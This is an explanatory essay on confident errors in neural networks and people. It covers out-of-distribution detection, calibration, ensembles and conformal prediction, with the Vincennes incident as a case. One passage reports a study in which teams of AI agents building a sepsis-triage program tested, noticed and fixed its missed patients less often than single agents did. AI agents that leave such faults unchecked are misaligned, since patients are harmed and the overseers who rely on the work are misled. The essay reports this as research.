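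That explanation fits the trivia study less well. Two Claude models' estimates improved after the task, while people's did not. People got 11.5 of 22 two-choice questions right but afterwards estimated 9.7, fewer than the 11 expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got 16.2 right and estimated 15.1. ChatGPT and Gemini were overconfident again. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and they differed from each other at least as much as chatbots differed from people.

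People and models that are far too confident can still be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. In the drawing game, a person's right answer had a 79% chance of carrying higher confidence than a wrong one. A figure of 50% would mean that confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The figures for ChatGPT and Gemini were 76% and 74%, although Gemini's is based on very few right answers. On the trivia questions, the figure was only 50% for people and 65% for Sonnet.

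The person who receives an answer can add a further error. Cash and colleagues cite work by Mark Steyvers and others in which users were more confident in a language model's answers than the model was, as measured by the probabilities it assigned to its words. They also cite Colombatto and Fleming's finding that people attribute more confidence to an AI system than to a person who gives the same answer. Users could therefore be overconfident in even a well-calibrated model's answers if those answers don't convey its uncertainty.

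### Crews and teams of agents

On the Vincennes, an adviser accepted one man's reports that the aircraft was diving and did not check the altitude on his own display. Groups of AI agents can also fail to check what a single agent would have checked.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both.

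With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. But more capable models weren't always worse in teams. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

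Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the records of each run. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 4 points.

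Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*: people in a group are less likely to act because each can leave it to someone else. It explained much less of the gap in the news task.

Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and give every agent a written safety specification. This remedy has a limit with people, as on the Vincennes, where another officer had largely taken over from the ship's air-defense coordinator.

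The comparison is also limited because the crew held a false belief about an aircraft, but the agents may not have been mistaken. They had to trade patients' lives against cost, so a program that missed more cases may have reflected a different choice. The study is good evidence that teams can leave problems unchecked, but it doesn't show that they become more confident in wrong answers. It also covered only Claude models.

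### The argument for a technical remedy

Software can inspect every input a network receives, and developers can install the same warning system on every copy. The case for relying on such a system has four premises:

1. Confident errors occur on unfamiliar inputs.
2. Software can measure how unfamiliar an input is, or how likely an answer is to be wrong.
3. It can do so before anyone acts on the answer.
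4. Someone, or something, can respond safely to the warning.

Some confident errors occur on unfamiliar inputs, such as the fire truck that a classifier labeled "fireboat". But a novelty detector misses errors on familiar cases, so its value depends on how common novel cases are. The table shows this for the judge from the first section, who is always 90% sure and is right on 91% of familiar cases and 10% of novel ones.

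| Share of cases that are novel | Share of confident errors that fall on novel cases |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% |

The judge is equally bad at novel cases in every row, but a perfect novelty detector would catch most of the confident errors where half the cases are novel and hardly any where novel cases are rare.

Plenty of evidence shows that language models make errors on ordinary inputs. The statements Gorbett and colleagues used include simple comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". Of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers, up to 37% were false. A model only had to call a claim true to accept it, so not all of these errors were confident. In other research, ChatGPT-4o predicted that it would get 17.1 of the 22 trivia questions right and got 13.8. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence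 in Answering Medical Questions* cites research in which language models expressed high confidence in their medical answers whether or not the answers were right.

Someone defending the first premise could reply that these questions only look ordinary. A question about a person's birthday has a familiar form, but the date may have appeared only once in the training text, or never. The reply is fair, but it makes the second premise harder to satisfy. Software that compares a question with past questions would not flag this one, so a detector would have to identify that the model lacks the fact. If "unfamiliar" is defined to include every case a judge gets wrong, the first premise is true by definition and does not help in building a detector.

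The premise is more defensible if it claims only that a confident answer is often much more likely to be wrong when the input is unfamiliar. That makes novelty detection worthwhile for a camera that will be exposed to new weather or new objects. It is a weaker reason to rely on novelty detection for a chatbot, which may confidently give wrong answers to questions that look just like the ones it gets right.

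## Anomaly detection: recognizing that an input is unfamiliar

*Anomaly detection* scores each input by how much it differs from past data and flags inputs that score above a threshold. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection when it monitors the inputs to a model.

For image classifiers, anomaly detection usually means spotting pictures that belong to none of the categories the classifier was trained on. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, because the classifier should still recognize it. A good detector should therefore ignore the blur and flag only pictures from unfamiliar categories. This proved a significant challenge for every method tested.

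### How detectors score an input

The simplest score is the classifier's own top probability, where a low value suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016. It can work even when the probabilities are far too high. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, a digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, but when a noise image was compared with a real digit, the digit had the higher top probability 90% of the time.

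The top probability can't separate the earlier cat photograph, with logits of 9 and 5, from the airplane photograph, with −5 and −9, since both got 98%. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also depends on how high the logits are:

energy = −log Σ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The energy is about −9 for the cat and +5 for the airplane, so a threshold between those values would separate them. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a network gave a familiar picture a probability of 1.00 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.2 and −7.1.

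Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that familiar and unfamiliar inputs will differ in energy, because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the cross-entropy loss. Liu and colleagues argue that training still tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs.

Other scores use a network's *features*, the numbers it computes just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input's features *f* lie from the average features *μ*ₖ of the nearest class, using the squared *Mahalanobis distance*:

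*D*² = minₖ (*f* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*ₖ).

The matrix *C* records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each feature's deviation by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. A deviation of 2 adds 4 to the sum for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but 0.25 for a feature with a standard deviation of 4.

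This distance assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud of points. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids that assumption by measuring the distance from the new input to its *k*-th nearest training example, after scaling every feature list to length 1.

A *generative model* learns the distribution of its training pictures and can calculate how likely any picture is under that distribution. This seems the most direct way to detect unfamiliar pictures, since a low likelihood should mean that a picture is unlike the training data.

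All of these methods learn from familiar examples only. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, also show the classifier a large, varied set of unfamiliar pictures during training and penalize it for being confident about them:

total loss = loss on familiar examples + λ × loss on outliers.

The outlier loss is smallest when the classifier gives every category the same probability, and λ sets how much this loss counts in training. Training on outliers also helped the classifier detect some kinds of input it had not seen. For example, a house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers could also detect emojis. Noisy versions of pictures were much less useful as outliers, because the classifier memorized that kind of noise and got no better at detecting anything else.

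### Two measures and a confusing convention

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. The noise detector scored 90% on this measure, where random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but anyone using a detector has to pick one. The *false positive rate at 95% true positives*, or FPR95, describes a single threshold. Its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive, and papers differ on this:

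| Positive class | What the threshold achieves | What FPR95 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs | Share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake |
| Familiar inputs | Lets 95% of familiar inputs through | Share of unfamiliar inputs missed |

Hendrycks and colleagues count unfamiliar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 measures false alarms, or familiar inputs flagged as unfamiliar. For a classifier trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, outlier exposure cut the FPR95 of the top-probability score from 34.9% to 9.5%. Liu and colleagues count familiar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 measures misses, or unfamiliar inputs accepted as familiar. The energy score lowered it from 51% to 33% on the same categories. Lower is better under both conventions, but a hospital worried about missing a new disease would need a different measure from one worried about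 overloading its staff with false alarms. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive.

### Distant and closely related inputs

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found that none was best in every test. The table gives AUROC for some of them when applied to a standard network trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. ASH simplifies the network's internal signals before computing a score.

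| Score | Closely related inputs | Distant inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 76% | 85% |
| Energy | 76% | 89% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55% | 74% |
| Nearest neighbor | 71% | 90% |
| ASH | 78% | 96% |

The labels "closely related" and "distant" are partly circular here, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by how hard they were for detectors. With so many categories, they found it hard to judge relatedness by meaning. On CIFAR-100, where they sorted by content, the top-probability score did slightly better on closely related pictures (80%) than on distant ones (78%). How similar pictures look to a person is therefore an imperfect guide to which inputs a detector will miss.

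Those results are from 2023. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), eight methods scored 94% to 99% on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, but only 75% to 81% on SSB-hard, a set of objects from 980 categories outside the original 1,000. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model trained on both images and text and reports 97% on a distant set of textures and 84% on a closely related set.

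A detector with a respectable AUROC can still make many errors at a practical threshold. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists an average FPR95 on distant pictures of 51% for the top probability and 38% for energy. Its AUROC figures for these scores match those of Zhang and colleagues, so it probably also counts unfamiliar inputs as positive. If so, a top-probability detector that catches 95% of the distant pictures also flags about half of the familiar ones.

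The best recent results come from features that a large network learned from huge collections of unlabeled pictures. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) combined Mahalanobis distance with features from DINOv3, a vision model of this kind, and got an average AUROC of 98% to 99% across nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. On the hardest pair, AUROC rose from 86% with the smallest version of the model to 97% with the largest.

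DINOv3 may well have seen pictures much like the "unfamiliar" ones during training, which would make them easier to tell apart from the familiar ones. It is less likely to have seen specialized pictures. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of industrial images, found that detectors built on CLIP generally did worse than specialized methods on the task where it compared them. Broad training seems to help mostly by giving the detector some information about what the unfamiliar things look like.

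### When the unfamiliar looks more likely

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model assigned the house numbers a *higher* likelihood than pictures of the kind it was trained on. The same thing happened when a model trained on pictures of clothing was tested on handwritten digits, and it happened with three types of generative model.

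Researchers measure likelihood in *bits per dimension*, where a lower number means a likelier picture. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464, and pictures of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so the difference comes to about 3,300 bits per picture. The model therefore assigned a typical house-number picture about 2³³⁰⁰ times the likelihood of a typical picture of an animal or vehicle.

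The effect did not occur in the other direction, when a model was trained on house numbers and tested on the CIFAR-10 pictures. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the effect partly to a difference in how much pixel values vary in the two sets.

The most likely outcome can also be very unusual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. But nearly all sequences from this coin contain about 600 heads, so anyone who saw 1,000 heads in a row would suspect a different coin. Similarly, an image with little variation may have a high likelihood but little resemblance to a typical training picture.

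Li and colleagues make a more general objection. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input *x* is unfamiliar are

prior odds × P(*x* | unfamiliar) / P(*x* | familiar).

A generative model trained on familiar data estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with familiar values drawn from a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar values from one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same anomaly score, although −2 is much more likely to be familiar. Its AUROC is 86%, whereas flagging high values gives 92%. But choosing that rule requires knowing that unfamiliar values tend to be high.

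A better model of familiar data can therefore be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues modeled the features of ImageNet pictures and found that detection improved steadily as they deliberately made the model fit less well.

### When detection cannot be learned

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that, under several sets of conditions, no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. For instance, if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no detector can avoid all errors, because the same input could be either. The paper notes that some of the conditions may not hold in practice.

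Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. A finite set of examples leaves gaps. A detector that accepts inputs in these gaps may let unfamiliar ones through, and one that rejects them may flag familiar inputs it hasn't seen. Fang and colleagues (2022) showed that for detectors of limited complexity, no fixed number of examples is always enough. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that removing the limit on complexity and letting the number of examples depend on the data doesn't solve the problem, which disproved one of the earlier paper's conjectures.

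They also found conditions under which detection works. Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one. A detector that accepts anything within that distance of a training example and flags the rest will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all familiar ones. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the same number of examples is enough in every case.

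That number can be very large when the distance is small. When the distance halves, the number of examples needed roughly doubles for every dimension of the space, so with ten features a detector could need about 1,000 times as many. This fits detectors' weaker benchmark results on closely related inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do better in practice than the negative theorems imply, because real data often has helpful properties, such as this separation.

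### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that the common methods can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs because they measure something other than whether an input came from a different distribution. Scores based on logits measure whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels to choose, and scores based on features measure whether the input produces unusual features.

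In one experiment, a network trained to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the two produced almost the same features. Using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

A better formula would not have fixed this, because the features lacked some of the necessary information. In larger tests, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on labeled features from both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which no real detector would have, and it still couldn't fully separate the harder sets. Selecting the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average, but the best features for detecting one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others. Choosing the features therefore requires knowing which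 kind of unfamiliar picture to expect.

Logit scores failed in other ways. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, which lowers a classifier's confidence in any one label even though the picture is familiar. The scores separated these pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. On striped textures, a category the network had never learned, they did about as well as guessing. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar inputs on average.

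Training a network on examples of unfamiliar things, called outlier exposure, helps it detect other unfamiliar things mainly when they resemble the examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It recognized bottles and cans as something else but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in new conditions. A network that has learned to be unsure about unusual pictures may also be unsure about a blurry picture of a dog that it could have recognized.

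People who build detectors can fairly reply that an imperfect measure can still be useful. The DINOv3 results also answer part of the objection. A network that learns without labels is more likely to represent the difference between cats and dogs than one trained only to separate cats from trucks. Li and colleagues had already tested this idea with an older model, DINOv2. They accept that larger models and broader training generally help, but the largest version of DINOv2 still had at least 5% error on a difficult set because some unfamiliar pictures had the same features as familiar ones.

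Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) accept much of the criticism in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* and try to build a better method. They point out that a single score can't show what kind of change has occurred. A corrupted picture and a picture from a new category can get the same score, even though the first might need cleaning and the second might require new training data. Their method, DISC, adds noise to an input, uses a generative model to remove it, and compares the results in several ways at several noise levels.

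They tested whether a classifier could use these measurements to distinguish five types of unfamiliar input. With ImageNet as the familiar data, it was right 62% of the time using DISC and 34% using ten ordinary scores together. With CIFAR-10, both approaches reached about 71%, so having several scores accounted for much of the benefit there. The classifier was trained on examples of each type, so the test doesn't show that DISC could identify a kind of change nobody had anticipated.

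Li and colleagues make a convincing case that these methods offer no general guarantee, especially for unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones. The methods may still be useful where unfamiliar inputs are very different or where designers know roughly what to expect. For example, a detector may work well with a camera that should only ever see car parts on a conveyor belt. Detection is harder for a driverless car, because each unfamiliar object on the road may differ from the last.

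### Why most alarms can be false

When novel inputs are rare, a detector with excellent benchmark scores can still be wrong about nearly every input it flags. Suppose it flags 95% of novel inputs and 5% of familiar ones. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 99%, about as good as the best results above. Suppose also that 1 input in 1,000 is novel. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are novel, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar inputs, so 95 of the 5,090 flagged inputs, or 1.9%, are novel.

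| Share of inputs that are novel | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 6 | 79% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

Hendrycks and colleagues tested their detectors with one unfamiliar input for every five familiar ones, which corresponds to the fourth row. AUROC would be the same in every row because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about this in 2016 and recommended also reporting a measure that accounts for the proportions.

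An alarm from this detector still multiplies the odds that an input is novel by 19, but those odds were very low to begin with. For half of the alarms to be right when 1 input in 1,000 is novel, the detector would have to flag only about 0.1% of familiar inputs while still catching 95% of novel ones. People who receive dozens of false alarms for every real one may stop checking the alarms.

### What the Vincennes crew noticed

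Flight 655 was 27 minutes late and about three miles from the center of its corridor. These small departures from the usual pattern of an airliner were taken as signs of an attack. The plane's steady climb was its most ordinary feature and should have been given more weight.

A distance score shows how weak the oddities were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that airliners leaving Bandar Abbas typically differ from their scheduled times by 20 minutes and from the center of the corridor by 3 miles, in the sense of standard deviations. If the two vary independently, the squared distance for Flight 655 is

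(27/20)² + (3/3)² = 1.8 + 1 = 2.8.

If the variation follows a bell curve, about 24% of ordinary flights would be at least this unusual. Including a climb rate exactly average for an airliner raises that share to 42%. A detector that flagged the most unusual 5% of airliners would not have flagged this one.

The crew could also have found something odd about many other flights. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate would have flagged about 89 of the roughly 1,775 commercial flights that passed through Oman's air traffic control center in a week.

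A flag would not have identified the aircraft. Being late is evidence of an attack only if attackers are more likely than airliners to miss the scheduled time. They probably are, since fighters don't follow an airline schedule, but the same is true of military aircraft on harmless patrols. An anomaly is a reason to investigate, and a late airliner was one of the possible explanations.

An ordinary-looking flight isn't necessarily safe either. An attacker that looked normal, as the Navy had warned one might, would be like the dogs that produced the same features as cats. A detector trained on airliners would give the attacker a low anomaly score, and making the detector more sensitive would also flag more late airliners.

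Whether something is an anomaly also depends on what the observer expects. Compared with past airliners, the aircraft's late departure was slightly unusual and its climb was normal, but the climb was an anomaly for anyone expecting it to dive and attack. A crew that had already decided the aircraft was an F-14 needed to look for signs that didn't fit an F-14, but it noticed signs that didn't fit an airliner instead.

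The crew's most unfamiliar task that morning was identifying an aircraft during the ship's first battle. An alarm about the unfamiliar situation would have given them reason to trust every identification less, including "F-14". Instead, they treated what seemed strange as information about the aircraft, which made the wrong identification look more certain.

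## Uncertainty estimation: measuring how far an answer can be trusted

*Uncertainty estimation* measures how likely an answer is to be wrong, whereas an anomaly detector measures how unusual the input is. In principle, uncertainty estimation can also catch errors on familiar cases, which an anomaly detector would miss.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest method, *temperature scaling*, divides all of a network's logits by one number, *T*, before the softmax:

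P(class *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

After training, developers run the network on labeled examples it hasn't trained on and choose the value of *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss. A value above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network gives the same answers with different confidence.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the benefit of temperature scaling with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sorted answers into 15 bins by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. For a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers instead raised the ECE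 to 25.5%, because it overfitted the held-out examples.

Guo and colleagues assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out examples. If some are unfamiliar, a single temperature for all inputs can't lower confidence on those in particular. In the earlier photographs of a cat and an airplane, "cat" scores 4 higher than "dog" both times. Setting *T* = 2 reduces the difference to 2, which lowers the probability of "cat" from 98% to 88% for both photographs. That may be about right for photographs of cats, but it is still much too high for the airplane.

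The ECE can hide this failure. For the judge in the first section's table, it is only 0.2 points.

### Bayesian networks and dropout

Many different sets of weights would fit a network's training data about equally well. If they give different answers to a new input, the data haven't settled the question. A *Bayesian neural network* turns this idea into a calculation:

1. Start with a prior probability for every possible set of weights, θ.
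2. Use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of weights that fit the training data.
3. Average the predictions of all the weights, in proportion to their probability:

P(*y* | *x*, data) = ∫ P(*y* | *x*, θ) P(θ | data) dθ.

If you draw many smooth curves through a few points on a graph, they run close together near the points and spread apart in the gaps. The spread measures epistemic uncertainty. For a large network, calculating this spread exactly would require an integral that nobody can compute, so researchers approximate it.

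*Monte Carlo dropout* is a popular way to estimate uncertainty that takes little compute. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in a network, normally only during training. In this method, developers leave it on when the network answers too. They run the same input many times, with different units off each time, and treat the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) tested whether the spread of dropout's predictions grows where data are missing. Small networks learned a wavy curve from 15, 50 or 150 points, with a gap in the middle. A Bayesian network and a *Gaussian process*, which assigns probabilities to curves directly, became less certain in the gap, but dropout's spread stayed about the same everywhere. It also stayed constant on a surface with a hole in the data, although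 the network's errors in the hole were large.

These were toy problems, and Djupskås and colleagues say the method needs more tests before anyone rejects it. They also found that combining dropout networks with different random starting weights partly solved the problem by widening the spread in the gap.

### Ensembles and disagreement

A *deep ensemble* averages the probabilities from several networks trained on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and order of examples. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend using about five networks in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*.

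An ensemble also offers a way to separate two kinds of doubt. Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when one label has all the probability and 1 when two labels have half each. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, uses a standard split:

entropy of the averaged answer = average entropy of the members' answers + disagreement.

The average member entropy stands for aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement for epistemic uncertainty. The table applies the formula to five cat-dog classifiers.

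| Members' answers | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five give "cat" 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Three give "cat" 99%, two give "dog" 99% | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| All five give each label 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, every member is nearly certain, but the averaged answer is only 60% "cat", and almost all of the entropy comes from disagreement among the members. This is how an ensemble should respond to an airplane. The third row would be appropriate for the cat half hidden behind a sofa. If the five networks in the first row are looking at an airplane, all of them are wrong and the ensemble gives no warning.

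The case in the first row can easily happen because the members share their training data and may all learn the same shortcut, even if they started from different weights.

Disagreement also tends to shrink as networks grow. Kirsch suggests that a large network behaves like an ensemble, averaging over many parts, so two large networks give similar answers just as two averages of 1,000 dice rolls are similar. He grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into ensembles of ensembles and tested them on pictures of house numbers. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them shrank and gradually became worse at detecting the house numbers. In a test with digit classifiers, wider networks also disagreed less about pictures of clothing, but they were slightly better at telling clothing from digits. Disagreement can therefore still rank inputs well as it shrinks, but in a large model it may never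 reach a threshold chosen for a small one.

### Distance-aware networks

Some methods lower a network's confidence directly as inputs get further from its training data. SNGP, a Google design from 2020, first limits the weights in each layer, so that very different inputs are less likely to get nearly the same features. It then replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which gives the logits a variance *v* that grows with distance from the training examples. The network divides the logits by √(1 + π*v*/8) before the softmax.

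Suppose *v* is close to 0 for the cat photograph and 100 for the airplane. For the cat photograph, the lead stays at 4 and the probability of "cat" stays at 98%. For the airplane, the lead falls to 0.63 and the probability of "cat" falls to 65%. The division works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input.

A related method, *density-aware calibration*, can be added to a trained network. It sets the temperature for each input based on how far the input is from its nearest known examples, measured at several layers (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*).

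Both methods work only if the network maps unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones. Li and colleagues' network produced nearly the same features for dogs as for cats, so there would be little distance to measure.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* produces a list of possible labels, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. *Uncertainty for Neural Networks, and Other Large Complicated Models*, an annotated reading list updated in February 2026, names it as probably the place to start in any real application. Here is a small example with nine labeled pictures that the model hasn't trained on and a target of 80%:

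1. Score each picture as 1 minus the probability the model gave its correct label. Suppose the scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90.
2. Find the score in position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.70.
3. For a new picture, list every label that would score 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

If the model gives a new picture 55% for "cat", 35% for "dog" and 10% for "fox", the list is "cat or dog".

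If the new picture comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. It therefore has an 80% chance of ranking in the first eight, in which case the list contains the correct label. The 80% chance holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces longer lists.

The argument requires old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, which means that we would give a sequence of cases the same probability in any order (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, *Calibrated and uncertain?*, 2025). A novel case breaks this condition because it differs systematically from the old ones. For example, a model with three labels, none of them "airplane", can't list the right answer for an airplane. If it gives the airplane 98% for "cat", its list contains only "cat", which looks like the most confident result possible.

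Like calibration, the guarantee is also an average, so it can hold even if the lists always miss a few rare novel cases.

Statisticians can correct for some shifts by giving the old cases different weights. Suppose the three pictures with the highest scores are night pictures, and nights will now make up two thirds of new pictures instead of one third. Each night picture should then count double and each day picture half. The six day pictures have a total weight of 3, the three old night pictures 6, and a new night picture 2, which adds up to 11. Scores up to 0.70 now cover only 7/11 of the weight, or 64%, so the threshold has to rise to 0.90, which covers 82%. The list then includes every label with a probability of at least 10%, including "fox".

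This correction requires knowing how much more common each kind of input has become. That can be estimated from new pictures without labels, but the correction also assumes that the relation between pictures and labels hasn't changed. The old data must also include some examples of every kind, because if it has never snowed in front of the camera, there are no snowy pictures to count more heavily.

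Other corrections need similar information. One method learns which temperature suits which conditions, but it needs labeled data from several conditions that resemble the future ones. Roschewitz and colleagues call this requirement "a highly impractical assumption". Another method chooses the temperature using randomly altered pictures and works only to the extent that the alterations resemble the real change.

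### Calibration when inputs shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared several of these methods on photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. The table gives the ECE (in percentage points) of ImageNet classifiers across all the distorted versions.

| Method | Median ECE | ECE exceeded in the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|
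| No correction | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Calibration got worse with stronger distortion for every method, but ensembles held up best, and five members gave most of the benefit. Dropout did fairly well here, though it did poorly on the later toy problems. On ad-click data, temperature scaling made predictions under shift worse than they were with no correction.

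Inputs from categories missing from the training data were harder. In one test, classifiers trained on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria were given sequences from those classes mixed with sequences from 60 others. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were right.

Ensembles may not help with inputs that are very far from the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods on artificial data with known true probabilities. The data were points on a plane in two overlapping classes, mostly within about 30 units of the center, and all six methods were reasonably well calibrated in that region. At distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units, the four methods based on neural networks, including an ensemble and dropout, mostly gave one class a probability near 100%, with an estimated uncertainty near zero. A Gaussian process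 gave each class a probability of about 50%, with high uncertainty.

This result is expected from Hein and colleagues' theorem, because the networks used ReLUs. Averaging five networks doesn't help if all five extend the same trend. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalizing from their three simple datasets, and blurred photographs are not far from the training data in this sense, so the result doesn't contradict Ovadia and colleagues' findings.

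They also explain why good calibration and caution about the unknown can conflict. Suppose a judge has seen *N* cases of some kind, and *s* of them belonged to class 1. A common estimate of the probability that the next one does is

(*s* + α) / (*N* + 2α).

One way to estimate the probability of class 1, when there are two classes, is to add α imaginary cases to each class before computing the frequency. With α = 0, the estimate is the plain frequency, which is right on average but reaches 100% after a single case from class 1. With α = 1, the estimate is 67% after that case and 50% with no cases. This caution biases the estimate, though the bias fades as cases accumulate. A judge that is sensibly cautious where it has little experience therefore can't also match the true frequencies perfectly.

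Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent image models were underconfident on familiar ImageNet pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points. Distribution shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it partly canceled the underconfidence. On a newly collected set of photographs, the recent models' ECE fell by 2 to 4 points, while older models' ECE rose by 2 to 5.

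This makes temperature scaling risky. Suppose a model is 10 points underconfident on familiar pictures, and a shift adds 10 points of overconfidence. Without correction, the two errors happen to cancel, and the model is calibrated after the shift. If temperature scaling had already corrected the underconfidence on familiar pictures, the model would now be 10 points overconfident. Something like this happened with EVA, another of the recent models. Under the two strongest levels of distortion, its ECE was 1.8 and 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it.

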